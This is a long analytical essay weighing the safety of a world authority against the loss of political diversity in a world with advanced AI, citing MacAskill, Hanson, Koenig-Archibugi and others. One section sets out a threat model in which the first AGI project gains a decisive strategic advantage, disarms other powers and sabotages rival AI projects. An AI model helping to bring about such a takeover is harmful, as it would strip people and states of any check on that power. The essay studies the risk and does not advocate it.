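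A race to claim resources in space could begin once robots can build more robots from asteroids or moons, because one small expedition could then grow into an industry. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming sovereignty over celestial bodies, but a world authority could rewrite the treaty, and nobody would have the force to stop it. Governments are more likely to prevent a race if they agree to divide the resources, or to delay claiming them, before anyone has the technology.

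A world authority would find it harder to impose the same values across space. A message to the nearest star and its reply would take more than eight years, so distant settlements would largely have to govern themselves unless AI systems with the same constitution went with them. If space were first divided among many different societies, their diversity might even become permanent, since each could defend its share.

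### The first AGI project as a de facto world government

A world authority might appear without a treaty. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. They present the note as work in progress and assume that developers will be able to make AI follow the values they choose.

Any such project would need someone to choose those values, write them into the constitution that the AGI follows, and settle the cases that the constitution leaves unclear. The most obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control how its AGI and later systems behaved.

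The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. If the explosion were large enough, AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The project would then have what MacAskill and Hadshar call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and sabotage rival AI projects. It could give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

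How likely this is depends on the speed, scale and concentration of progress. Faster progress turns the same time lead into a larger gap in capability. In a simple model where a rival is six months behind, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Scale matters because the growth might soon run out. If it stopped after three doublings, the leader could be at most eight times ahead, and the lead would vanish once the rival had also doubled three times. The leader would have to turn its temporary advantage into lasting control before then. Concentration is the degree to which one project can manage without outsiders. If the project depended on foreign companies for chips, those companies' governments could slow it down by withholding the chips.

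Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more military power, can watch what it does and can take it over. A single state's project would not face that check, though other states could demand access to the AI by threatening war or cutting off chip-making components. A group of governments would be less likely to become an autocracy, which is one reason MacAskill and Hadshar favour a multilateral project. But it would also be the hardest of the three for outsiders to stop, since it would have more military power, fewer enemies and perhaps the entire chip supply chain.

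The argument is weakest where it moves from better software to control of the world. Factories and armies take time to build, and several states already have nuclear weapons they could threaten to use in the meantime. MacAskill and Hadshar allow for this by saying the project would win unless others quickly restrained it. They also claim only that current evidence cannot rule out progress that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. Such progress may still be unlikely.

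If an AGI project did become a world authority, the consequences for political diversity would be severe, because its board would acquire general powers before anyone had agreed what it was allowed to do with them. A treaty organisation at least begins with a charter and with members who can insist on limits.

### A competent government with the wrong goal

Robin Hanson worries about a competent world government, whereas Tabarrok feared an incompetent one. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that a world government like today's governments would probably not last long, because governments seem to become less competent and less accountable as they grow, and because people would resist it.

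Hanson invented futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and the government adopts the policies that traders in betting markets expect to achieve them. He thinks it could be much more competent than existing governments, perhaps competent enough to run the world. The result would depend on the goal. A government that pursued a long-term aim that a collapsed civilisation could not achieve might be what humanity needs to reach the stars. But if its goal were to survive for as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might prevent rivals from arising while cultural drift caused its comfortable population to shrink towards extinction.

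This scenario involves no tyrant and perhaps no unhappy citizens. Precautions against dictatorship, such as elections and an independent press, might not prevent it, because voters might approve of the government at every stage.

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that competent government could make some places adapt much better and others much worse. He expects this variation to be useful in the long run, though the transition might be painful. A single world government would remove that variation, so if it chose badly, no better-governed society would exist to replace it.

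No country has adopted futarchy, so no one knows how competently it would govern. The warning would hold even if futarchy governed poorly, because AI administrators could give a government with any constitution the competence that futarchy is supposed to provide.

### Tyranny or civil war

Earlier critics of a world state had no such technology in mind, and they disagreed about what would go wrong. Kant expected despotism followed by anarchy. The political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote of "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny", in which one power would hold all the means of violence and no other power could limit it. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, thought that any move towards a world state would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war", because the more power the centre had, the harder states would fight to control it. Pierre Dubois had similarly predicted, around 1306, endless wars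 and rebellions that no ruler could put down because of the distances, the number of people and their local differences.

Only Arendt clearly describes a lock-in. The civil war Waltz feared could be a catastrophe, especially if both sides had nuclear weapons, but it would break up the world state. Kant expected a world despotism to collapse too, because he thought laws lose their force as the territory they cover grows. That was reasonable in 1795, when an order could take months to cross an empire. But AI might enforce laws equally well at any distance, so the despotism Kant predicted could arise without collapsing.

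These objections are claims about how politics works, so evidence can count for or against them. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, set out to test them. He points out in *The Universal Republic* (2024) that some leading theorists had dismissed a world state just by citing Kant, although two centuries of data have accumulated since Kant wrote.

His universal republic is a democratic, federal state open to every population on Earth. It can raise taxes and make and enforce binding laws on important matters, but it leaves most decisions to national and local governments. It need not have a monopoly on force. It counts as democratic if it protects free speech, free association and access to independent information, and if all adults can choose and remove key officials in free, fair and frequent elections.

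### Testing the objections on national data

Koenig-Archibugi first built statistical models of how long democracies survive. He used 120 years of data from most of the world's countries, including geographical, economic, cultural and social variables. To decide which of them mattered, he used a machine-learning method called the lasso. Ordinary regression chooses a weight for each variable so as to make the prediction error as small as possible. The lasso instead minimises

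prediction error + λ × (the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights),

where λ sets how heavily large weights count against a model. Variables that contribute little end up with a weight of exactly zero and drop out. This reduces the danger of finding patterns that are really coincidences, which is considerable when there are many variables and not very many democratic breakdowns.

He then used the models to predict how long democracy would last in a hypothetical country containing the whole world, which would have extreme diversity of languages, religions and ethnic groups and high economic inequality. He assumed that the country began as a democracy.

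The results did not support the sceptics. *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2025), a synopsis of the book, describes the probability that a world state would stay democratic in the long run as "rather high", and similar to the average for countries that had been democratic at some point since 1900.

Koenig-Archibugi's models are useful evidence against the claim that diversity and inequality would doom a world democracy. The Cato Institute essay had argued that the world's average level of political development was closer to that of Germany in 1933 or Russia in 1917 than to modern Western Europe's. The models take many of the relevant conditions into account and still do not predict collapse. *Debate* (2022), a study in the *Journal of Democracy*, provides some independent support. It covers 1920 to 2019 and finds that competition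 between parties helps democracies survive whether or not they are rich, and that democracies have more often survived backsliding than broken down.

But being about as durable as the average democracy is only moderately reassuring, because that average includes Weimar Germany and Chile before its 1973 coup. The risk of failure is more serious for the world than for a single country, since other democracies remain when one country's fails.

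### A state with no neighbours

Every country in the data had an outside world. Supporters of democracy could flee abroad and organise there, foreign governments could impose sanctions, and citizens could compare their lives with those of people elsewhere. A statistical model estimates the effect of a condition by comparing cases with and without it. No country has ever lacked an outside world, so the models cannot estimate the effect of its absence.

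The absence of foreign powers might also help a world democracy survive. Foreign powers have protected democracies, but they have also destroyed them, as when Germany occupied Czechoslovakia and the United States backed the 1954 coup in Guatemala. A world state would be safe from invasion and foreign plots. We therefore cannot tell from national data whether a world democracy would break down more or less often than the models predict.

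A more serious problem is that a world democracy might not recover from a breakdown. Many countries that lost their democracy later regained it, but often with foreign help. Suppose a world democracy had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, and one breakdown in ten was irreversible. Its chance of getting through 1,000 years of democratic rule without falling into permanent tyranny would be about 37%. If every breakdown were irreversible, the chance would be about 0.004%.

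Koenig-Archibugi's simulation deals with the chance of a breakdown, but AI enforcement and the loss of neighbouring states would probably have their largest effect on the chance of recovery. Countries' experience provides much less evidence about recovery. AI could also entrench a democracy, for instance by refusing to carry out a coup, but there are no data on that.

Democracy Without Borders' *Book review*, a campaigner's review of the book, calls the evidence from countries imperfect but valuable. That is fair for the first decades of a world state, when its police and judges would still be human and its citizens would remember living in separate countries. It is much less convincing for the centuries over which a lock-in would matter.

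### Would people agree to it?

Koenig-Archibugi rules out conquest as a way to create a world state, because nine states have nuclear weapons and 27 million soldiers and paramilitaries are on active duty. The superintelligent project that Forethought describes might be able to disarm them all, so his conclusion holds only while no one has a large enough lead to do that. Without conquest, a world state would require the consent of governments, and in many countries that consent would depend partly on voters.

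People are more open to a world government than its critics assume. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) reports a survey of more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, conducted between 2017 and 2021. These countries had 54% of the world's population, according to Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy. They included China, Egypt, India, Kenya and Russia as well as several Western democracies, according to Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations.

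Ghassim and Pauli randomly divided people into groups and asked each group how far it supported or opposed a different version of world government:

| Version | What people read about it |
|---|---|
| Unspecified | No details |
| Democratic | People worldwide would have representation through "free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation" |
| Global issues | It would have "the right and the power" to deal with issues like climate change, world poverty and international peace, while national governments kept control of issues that are not global |
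| Pandemic (2021 only) | The same, with the coronavirus pandemic as the example |
| Combined | Democratic, and focused on global issues or the pandemic |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, differences between the groups' answers show the effect of the wording. When the proposal had no details, a majority opposed it, with every country weighted equally. Describing it as democratic, as focused on global issues, or as both raised support significantly and produced clear international majorities in favour. Support tended to be higher in countries that were more populous, poorer, weaker or less free.

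The United States was the exception, with no version winning a majority there. Global Governance Forum's *Public Support for a World Parliament is Surprisingly Strong and Widespread* reports a similar pattern in a separate 15-country poll about a world parliament. In that poll, 38% of Americans were in favour and 42% against, compared with 63% and 13% in Japan. Weaker American support matters because a world authority could hardly control nuclear weapons or advanced AI if the United States stayed outside it.

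Approving of an idea in a survey is also much easier than giving up power. Democracy Without Borders notes that support is far lower when a question mentions giving up national independence or sovereignty than when it says nations cannot solve problems alone. In the global-issues version, national governments would keep all other powers, so the answers are better evidence of support for a limited authority than for a government with general powers. The descriptions also didn't mention whether a country could leave or whether AI would enforce the rules. Someone could support every version in the survey and still oppose a constitution that no later generation could change.

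### Can anything last that long?

A sceptic can accept that all these mechanisms are possible and still doubt that any regime would last forever. Rulers have often claimed that theirs would, but Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted 12 years and the Soviet Union lasted 69. The Catholic Church has survived far longer, but it has changed its teaching on religious freedom and lending at interest, among other things. On this view, only extinction or a collapse without recovery is permanent, because nobody would be left who could reverse it. The sceptic concludes that bad values would eventually fade, so a world authority that greatly reduced the risk of extinction would be worth some centuries of misrule.

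Earlier empires had mortal rulers, human police and foreign rivals. A global regime with AI enforcement might have none of these, so the failures of those empires are weak evidence that it would fail too. But the claim that such a regime could last for thousands of years assumes that engineers could build an institution that worked for that long without a serious fault, and nobody has ever built one. Even a 0.1% chance of collapse each year from unforeseen faults would leave the regime almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years.

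The sceptic may be right that literal permanence is unlikely, but a thousand years of slavery would still be terrible, and it could harm far more people than all past tyrannies combined.

The same scepticism weakens the case for a protective authority. If no institution can last for thousands of years, an inspectorate that guards laboratories will eventually collapse, and the risk of extinction will then rise again unless better defences have arrived. Anyone who believes that an inspectorate could last that long must also accept that it could enforce a mistake for just as long.

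## What political diversity is worth and what it costs

A mistake that lasts for thousands of years is worse if some other society would have avoided it, which is one reason to want many different societies. People who praise political diversity usually have several other reasons too, and these do not all support the same arrangement. Some require separate governments, but a single world state with free citizens would satisfy at least one.

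### Four reasons for diversity

Societies can learn from one another's experiments. MacAskill's example is Shenzhen, where Deng Xiaoping set up a special economic zone in 1979 with more liberal policies than the rest of China. Average yearly income there grew two-hundredfold over forty years. In Quillette's *The Problems with Longtermism*, the reviewer Matt Johnson objects that this was hardly an experiment, because similar market reforms had already worked in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But Deng could copy those reforms only because other governments had been free to try them while China's refused. A world state could still run experiments in its own cities, as China did, but if it refused to, there would be no other countries for it to learn from.

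Political diversity can also keep errors local. Suppose ten states each have an independent 10% chance per century of adopting a ruinous farm policy. The chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion, whereas a single world government with the same chance of error would have a 10% chance of imposing the policy on everyone. The real advantage is smaller because states copy one another's mistakes. There is also a 65% chance in this example that at least one state adopts the policy. Separate states are therefore safer when a mistake hurts mainly the people who make it, but more dangerous when one state's mistake hurts everyone, as a leaked pathogen might.

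Uncertainty about values is another reason to keep political diversity. If people everywhere would eventually agree on the right values, a single society might find them on its own. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call such widespread agreement "pretty unlikely" in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* In *Convergence and Compromise*, the Forethought paper behind that view, they reject attempts to predict it from present moral agreement or past moral progress. Free people within one state can hold and defend many different values, but some values concern the law itself, such as whether animals have legal rights. People can see how such a law works only if some government passes it, which requires separate jurisdictions, though they need not be sovereign.

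The final reason to value political diversity is that people should be able to live by their own values. Schmidt (2023) argues in *The Freedom of Future People* that liberals should care about freedom in the distant future as well as the present. People can have this freedom without there being many states. Having many states also doesn't guarantee it, since a hundred different dictatorships would be diverse but leave almost nobody free.

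Respect for people's own values also remains a reason to preserve diversity when the other reasons no longer apply. Someone who values diversity only as a way of finding the right answer could end it once that answer was found. The philosopher Eric Schliesser complains in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) that MacAskill pays too little attention to conscience. If conscience matters in itself, people should be free to refuse even a way of life that everyone else has correctly judged to be best.

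### The morally exploratory world and the lock-in paradox

MacAskill argues for diversity mostly from uncertainty about values. In *What We Owe the Future*, he writes that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". In a morally exploratory world, people can try different ways of living, argue about them and change their minds. His ideal is the "long reflection", a stable period, perhaps many centuries long, in which humanity is safe from calamity and works out what a flourishing society would be before it does anything irreversible.

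He does not think such a world would survive if everyone left everyone else alone, because ideologies that built the strongest armies and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress the rest. He calls the resulting problem the lock-in paradox, since we have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His candidates include free speech and international limits, modelled on antitrust law, on how populous any one country can become.

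A society can fix the rules of an argument without deciding who wins it, so the paradox is not a contradiction. But the rules are not neutral. Free speech is incompatible with a theocracy that punishes blasphemy, and a population limit might conflict with a religion that commands large families. A morally exploratory world therefore excludes some societies from the start, and its supporters have to defend that choice on moral grounds.

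Hanson raises a different problem in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on Overcoming Bias. Any central power strong enough to hold a long reflection, or to stop nations from competing, could itself lock in values, and he says MacAskill does not consider this risk. The risk depends on what the central power has to do. A defensive alliance could enforce a ban on conquest without governing its members. A limit on national populations is much worse for anyone who fears central power, because somebody would have to control births or migration, or break up countries the size of India and China.

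Schliesser argues in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Crooked Timber, 2022) that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse. Two earlier proposals cover those institutions in more detail.

### Nozick's framework and the Archipelago

The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that "utopia will consist of utopias". *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) takes this line as a starting point for thinking about society after AGI. Nozick thought people differ too much for any one community to be best for all of them. He proposed a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities, while a minimal state protects everyone from force, theft and fraud. The framework works as a filter because communities that people dislike lose members and have to change or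 close, so nobody needs to know in advance which will succeed.

The blogger Scott Alexander developed a similar idea in an essay that survives in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, radical capitalists another, and each writes a charter that its members accept when they join. A united government called UniGov then takes on several tasks:

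- It bans war, and uses a shared army against any community that invades another.
- It stops communities from harming each other indirectly, for example through carbon emissions.
- It lets each community decide how much outside media to admit.
- It guarantees that anyone can leave, and pays for the journey.
- It sets rules for raising children, and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities.
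- It taxes people who benefit from one community's schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

UniGov already has a good deal to do, since it regulates child-rearing, carbon and taxes, although Alexander says that it does very little and *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes its mandate as a very narrow one, to protect the right to leave. Its power over indirect harm could grow further. Alexander's essay begins by showing that people can justify banning almost anything, from large sodas to gay marriage, by claiming that it causes indirect harm. Moving to separate islands settles many such disputes, because people who hate tobacco advertisements can live where there are none. But people on one island could still claim that another island's schools breed terrorists or that its AI laws endanger everybody, and UniGov would have to rule on the claim.

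### When better societies win out

Nozick's filter favours good societies only if societies grow because people want to live in them, so it requires a ban on conquest above all. When a worse society conquers a better one, it also replaces the people who would have noticed that the old society was better. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today would regard the result as moral progress.

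Free movement is another condition. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill supports "fairly free migration" so that people can leave unattractive societies for better ones. Ramsahoye describes a possible future in which borders are completely closed and AI screens every message from outside. Good and terrible societies would then exist side by side forever, and nobody could move between them or learn from them.

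If communities cannot pass on their cultures, complete openness is also dangerous, because one culture could spread everywhere, perhaps through propaganda that AI tailors to each reader. Ramsahoye wants borders open enough for people and ideas to move, but protected enough to prevent a hostile takeover. This is hard to arrange because a government that can block propaganda can also block news of a better life elsewhere. Alexander's compulsory class for children is meant to get around this problem.

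Population growth can also decide the outcome. If two societies start equal in size and one grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 1%, the first will be about 19 times as large after 300 years. MacAskill accepts that faster growth does not make a society morally superior, so he wants reason, empathy and persuasion to have more influence on the outcome.

Even with all these conditions in place, migration reflects only the preferences of those who can move, which excludes animals and future generations. A country that grew rich by running dangerous laboratories might attract millions of people while putting the whole world at risk.

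### Political experiments as a safety measure

Diversity might also help humanity survive. Porter and Gibbons develop this argument from John Rawls's theory of justice in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*. Rawls imagined people choosing their society's principles from an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides who they will be. Because they do not know which generation they belong to, they have to choose principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political liberty, which includes an equal vote for everyone.

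Porter and Gibbons reply that nobody would want earlier generations to have followed principles that made extinction more likely. Democracies have three weaknesses in dealing with this risk. Most voters know little about politics, because learning more takes time and one vote rarely changes anything. Voters also have little reason to correct their biases, and may lose friends if they do. Politicians who need to win the next election favour quick, visible benefits over protection against distant dangers.

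None of this proves that another system would be safer, and Porter and Gibbons do not claim that it would. They argue that since nobody knows which political system best limits existential risk, justice should allow societies to find out. One society might give more power to informed voters, and another might choose its legislators by lot. Porter and Gibbons compare the choice of system to betting on a series of horse races after seeing only one of the horses, a colt with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in worse shape, but the bettor has no good reason to bet on the colt in every race.

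They call this approach political experimentalism, and they require experiments to respect the other basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, which rules out ordinary dictatorships. They also accept that other arguments for democracy, such as Rawls's claim that an equal vote supports self-respect, might outweigh the risk of extinction.

Learning from these experiments would be difficult. Nobody can compare how systems handle extinction, so Porter and Gibbons propose judging them by how well they make informed, long-term decisions in general. Even for smaller disasters, direct evidence would accumulate slowly. Suppose one system had a 0.1% chance of a serious laboratory accident each year and another had a 0.2% chance. If ten countries tried each system for a century, we should expect one accident under the first and two under the second, too few to show which system is safer.

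Experiments may also be hard to reverse. Johnson points out in Quillette that democracies can correct themselves by removing bad leaders, and citizens who gave up the vote might be unable to get it back. This suggests starting with reforms that voters can undo, such as adding a chamber chosen by lot to an elected parliament. Johnson also objects to using cities full of real people as laboratories when political scientists can study existing societies. But comparing those societies is informative only because they differ, which partly weakens his objection.

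By this argument, even someone who cares only about survival has a reason to want political diversity. But that does not give every experimenting society a right to build whatever it likes, because a country can test a new way to choose its leaders without also testing whether unregulated pathogen research is safe.

### Values that competition could wear away

Political diversity without any common authority causes harm that builds up slowly. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the hunter-gatherers they displaced, but they could get more food from the same land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move,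 die or take up farming.

Something similar could happen to digital minds. If their owners could copy and modify them freely, the minds most devoted to work might multiply while traits with no economic use disappeared. Bostrom suggested that, in an extreme case, even consciousness might disappear. In space, settlers who used all their resources to reproduce and claim more territory might crowd out those who used some for other purposes.

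Modern life may make this seem less likely than it is. Many people are rich enough to keep customs that bring no material benefit, and technology changes so fast that no practice has time to displace all the alternatives. Assadi warns that both conditions could end if growth reached its physical limits.

He identifies three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong coordination between independent groups could do the same. For example, in the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited licences, divided the sea into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along by one place each day, and they enforced the system themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands could before farmers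 had ships able to reach them.

Coordination is harder between states that expect each other to cheat. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest whose entrants had to write software for checking nuclear disarmament that looked trustworthy but was rigged. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead, which would let a state get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

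If competition is sure to win without any of these safeguards, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With illustrative chances of 70%, 60% and 50%, the result is at least 21%, assuming humanity does not first go extinct or lose control to AI. The formula does not determine the actual chances, but it shows that someone who dismisses the danger has to be very confident in at least one safeguard.

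Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad. Competition shaped much of the present world, which contains a great deal that people value. But he worries that a future shaped only by competition could fall far short of the best one, because what spreads is not necessarily good.

The best reply is that a world government could do more damage, faster. Assadi himself warns that moving towards one increases the risk of global tyranny, and he suggests that coordination between states may be more promising. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under central bodies that regulate competition than under competition itself. A slow loss of values leaves states time to agree on specific limits, such as rules on how far companies may alter digital minds. This reply is less convincing if digital minds can evolve within a few years, because a treaty might take longer to negotiate.

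### Nation states as an existing lock-in

Competition between nation states may already be locked in, because no powerful state would give up its power to a body that could end the competition. The abolition of slavery is not a counterexample, because it changed how states treated people, not how states treated each other.

That behaviour has also changed, though. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and now share a currency. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has not been conquered since, although it has relied on a regional defence treaty. Competition between great powers has persisted and still drives the development of dangerous weapons. But states that stay separate now could still form a union in a hundred years, whereas the subjects of a world state with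 AI enforcement might never be able to dissolve it.

### Whether better arguments win

A morally exploratory world also depends on good arguments beating bad ones. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, doubts that this reliably happens in open debate. An argument can persuade people by exploiting a weakness in how they reason, and if everyone shares the weakness, they may all fail to notice.

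Suppose the AI systems of a civilisation devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible find a convincing argument for a new design that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. If the argument convinces them because of a flaw they all share, the civilisation could rebuild itself around something worthless. Hanson's more ordinary concern is that expert deliberation has not been a major cause of changes in values so far.

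The philosopher Hanno Sauer is more optimistic, arguing in *Moral Teleology* (2023) that the right combination of mechanisms and institutions creates pressure for moral improvement. If he is right, progress does not depend on the better side winning every debate. People can also compare how societies turn out. Outcomes are harder to fake than arguments, though a society whose values have changed may misjudge the results.

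Dai's worry is a reason for political diversity, because people in one society may spot a flaw that everyone in another has missed. But having separate societies would give little protection if they all relied on copies of the same few AI systems.

### Protecting states that oppress their people

A rule against outside interference in societies can also shield rulers who mistreat their own people. Alexander gives the example of a lesbian atheist born to devout parents in a Christian colony. Her parents agreed to its charter, but she never did. UniGov would fly her to another island, but a young child may not know she can leave, and an adult may have to abandon her family to do so. Alexander admits he has no perfect solution.

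Outsiders have sometimes ended terrible practices. Ramsahoye mentions the British East India Company's 1829 ban on burning widows. The company was a conqueror that ruled for profit, so its rule is a poor general model for protecting people. Indian reformers such as Ram Mohan Roy had campaigned against the practice for years, and outsiders can support such campaigners without ruling their country.

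A world government powerful enough to end all oppression could also impose one form of it everywhere. The case for tolerating an oppressive state rests on that danger and on the fear of war. The idea that people should live by their own values does not support tolerating such a state, because its victims cannot do so. The best way to defend diversity is therefore to protect societies from conquest without protecting governments from criticism or emigration.

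This defence still leaves some people without help. North Korea punishes citizens who try to leave. It also has nuclear weapons, so an outside authority that tried to free its citizens by force would risk the kind of catastrophe the authority was supposed to prevent.

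## Weighing a safer world against a less varied one

If a world authority would make humanity safer but less varied, someone has to decide whether the safety is worth the loss of variety. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, that would settle the matter quickly. Anyone who follows it chooses whatever maximises the probability of an "OK outcome", which he defined as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

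In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi test the rule on an imaginary case they call Strong World Government. In it, small terrorist groups can make bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

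A follower of Maxipok would have to support this government, because it lowers the risk of extinction and a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi think this is the wrong choice, and *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, describes it as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

### Survival and quality in one formula

To compare the two effects, MacAskill and Assadi use two quantities. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, on a scale where a future with a catastrophe counts as zero. The expected value of the future is then P × K. The letter b marks the baseline, in which the decision-maker does nothing useful, and x marks the action under consideration. The gain from the action is

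PxKx − PbKb.

Adding and subtracting PxKb turns this into

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The action's existential impact, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the change in the chance of survival multiplied by the value the future would have had without the action. Its trajectory impact, Px(Kx − Kb), is the change in the value of a surviving civilisation multiplied by the chance that it survives.

In the Strong World Government case, let the future without the government be worth 1 if humanity survives. Then Kb is 1, Kx is 0.95, Pb is 0.99 and Px is 1. The gain is

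(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

So the government does more harm than good, and a follower of Maxipok misses this by looking only at the 0.01.

Maxipok can also lead to opposite choices about two governments with the same expected value, because it treats a certain small loss differently from a small chance of a total one. Suppose the government instead had a 95% chance of leaving civilisation as good as before and a 5% chance of ruining it permanently. The expected value would still be 0.95, but permanent ruin is an existential catastrophe. A follower of Maxipok would therefore reject the government, because it would remove a 1% risk and add a 5% risk.

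### When the government comes out ahead

MacAskill and Assadi use only one set of numbers. The calculations below, which are not theirs, each change one assumption and keep the rest.

| Change to the original case | Value without the government | Value with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.04 |
| The government removes only half of the 1% risk | 0.99 | 0.945 | −0.045 |
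| The risk this century is 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| The risk this century is one in six | 0.83 | 0.95 | +0.12 |
| The 1% risk returns every century, for six centuries | 0.94 | 0.95 | +0.01 |
| Later generations have an 80% chance of undoing the loss | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The benefit equals the 5% loss when the risk is also 5%. At Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, the benefit of the government would far exceed the loss, but that estimate covers every cause of existential catastrophe, and a government that stopped bioterrorists would remove only part of that risk.

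How long the danger lasts matters as much as how large it is. If the 1% risk returned every century and the government removed it each time, the chance of surviving without the government would fall to about 95.1% after five centuries and 94.1% after six (0.99^6 ≈ 0.941). From the sixth century on, each century would be worth more in expectation with the government than without it. The total expected value since the start would not be greater with the government until the tenth century, because the first five centuries would be worth more without it. If the dangerous period ended after three centuries, the total would never be greater with the government.

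The choice also depends on whether the 5% loss can be reversed. Let q be the chance that later generations undo it soon enough for the delay not to matter. The expected loss from the government is then (1 − q) × 5%, which equals the 1% the government saves when q is 80%. If the risk were 3%, the loss and the saving would be equal when q is 40%.

A temporary world government looks much better than a permanent one, even if it is harsh. Suppose civilisation could last 1,000 equally valuable centuries, and the government dissolved after three. Losing 5% of the value of those three centuries is equivalent to losing 0.15 of a century, and losing 50% is equivalent to losing 1.5 centuries. Removing a 1% risk of extinction this century saves an expected ten centuries or so. MacAskill and Assadi's example therefore counts against world government mainly because the loss is permanent.

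A temporary world government would still be a risky choice, because its founders would have to be right that it would end. With the original numbers, they would need to be more than 80% sure that later generations could restore what was lost. Few people could be that sure about an institution with authoritarian powers and no rivals. Knowing that their misery was a small fraction of history also wouldn't console the people who had to live under such a government for three centuries.

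### Are futures all or nothing?

Maxipok would still be a good rule if all surviving civilisations were about equally valuable. Kx and Kb would then be nearly the same whatever anyone did, so the trajectory impact would be close to zero. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

MacAskill and Assadi call a strict version of this idea Dichotomy. It holds that the future's possible values form two clusters, one near zero and one very high, and that no action can move the future outside them. Maxipok follows if people can change the chance of a future in the low cluster and differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between them. If Dichotomy were true, the Strong World Government case could not arise as described, because the government would leave civilisation either almost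 as good as it could be or almost worthless.

One argument for Dichotomy is a version of moral convergence, in which any civilisation above some threshold of decency gradually improves until it is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity capturing an object that comes close enough. On this view, a civilisation that achieved 1% of the possible value would be good enough to reach 90% eventually.

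One objection is that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might refuse to hear any argument that could change his mind. Future people might also be mistaken about morality, or be bound by their ancestors' decisions.

Wealth might seem to solve this problem, because selfish wants are satisfied sooner than moral ones. Suppose someone gets satisfaction ln(x) from spending x units on herself and 0.001y from spending y units on good causes. She would spend the first 1,000 units on herself, because each brings her more satisfaction than giving it away would, and give the rest to good causes. If she had a million units, she would give away 99.9% of them. A very rich civilisation could therefore devote most of its resources to good causes even if its members had only a weak wish to do good.

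But some selfish wants may never run out, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their combined demand has no limit either. And people who give to good causes are relying on their own beliefs about what is good. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a civilisation that spends its wealth on endless temples to its favourite god. This last point seems to me their best reply, because wealth gives people more power to act on their moral beliefs without making those beliefs any more accurate.

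### A ceiling on value

Dichotomy could also be true if there is a limit to how good the world can be and most surviving civilisations would get close to it. If a hundred billion happy, free people lived in peace on an unspoiled Earth, hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% chance of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that such a world already has a large part of the value any world could have.

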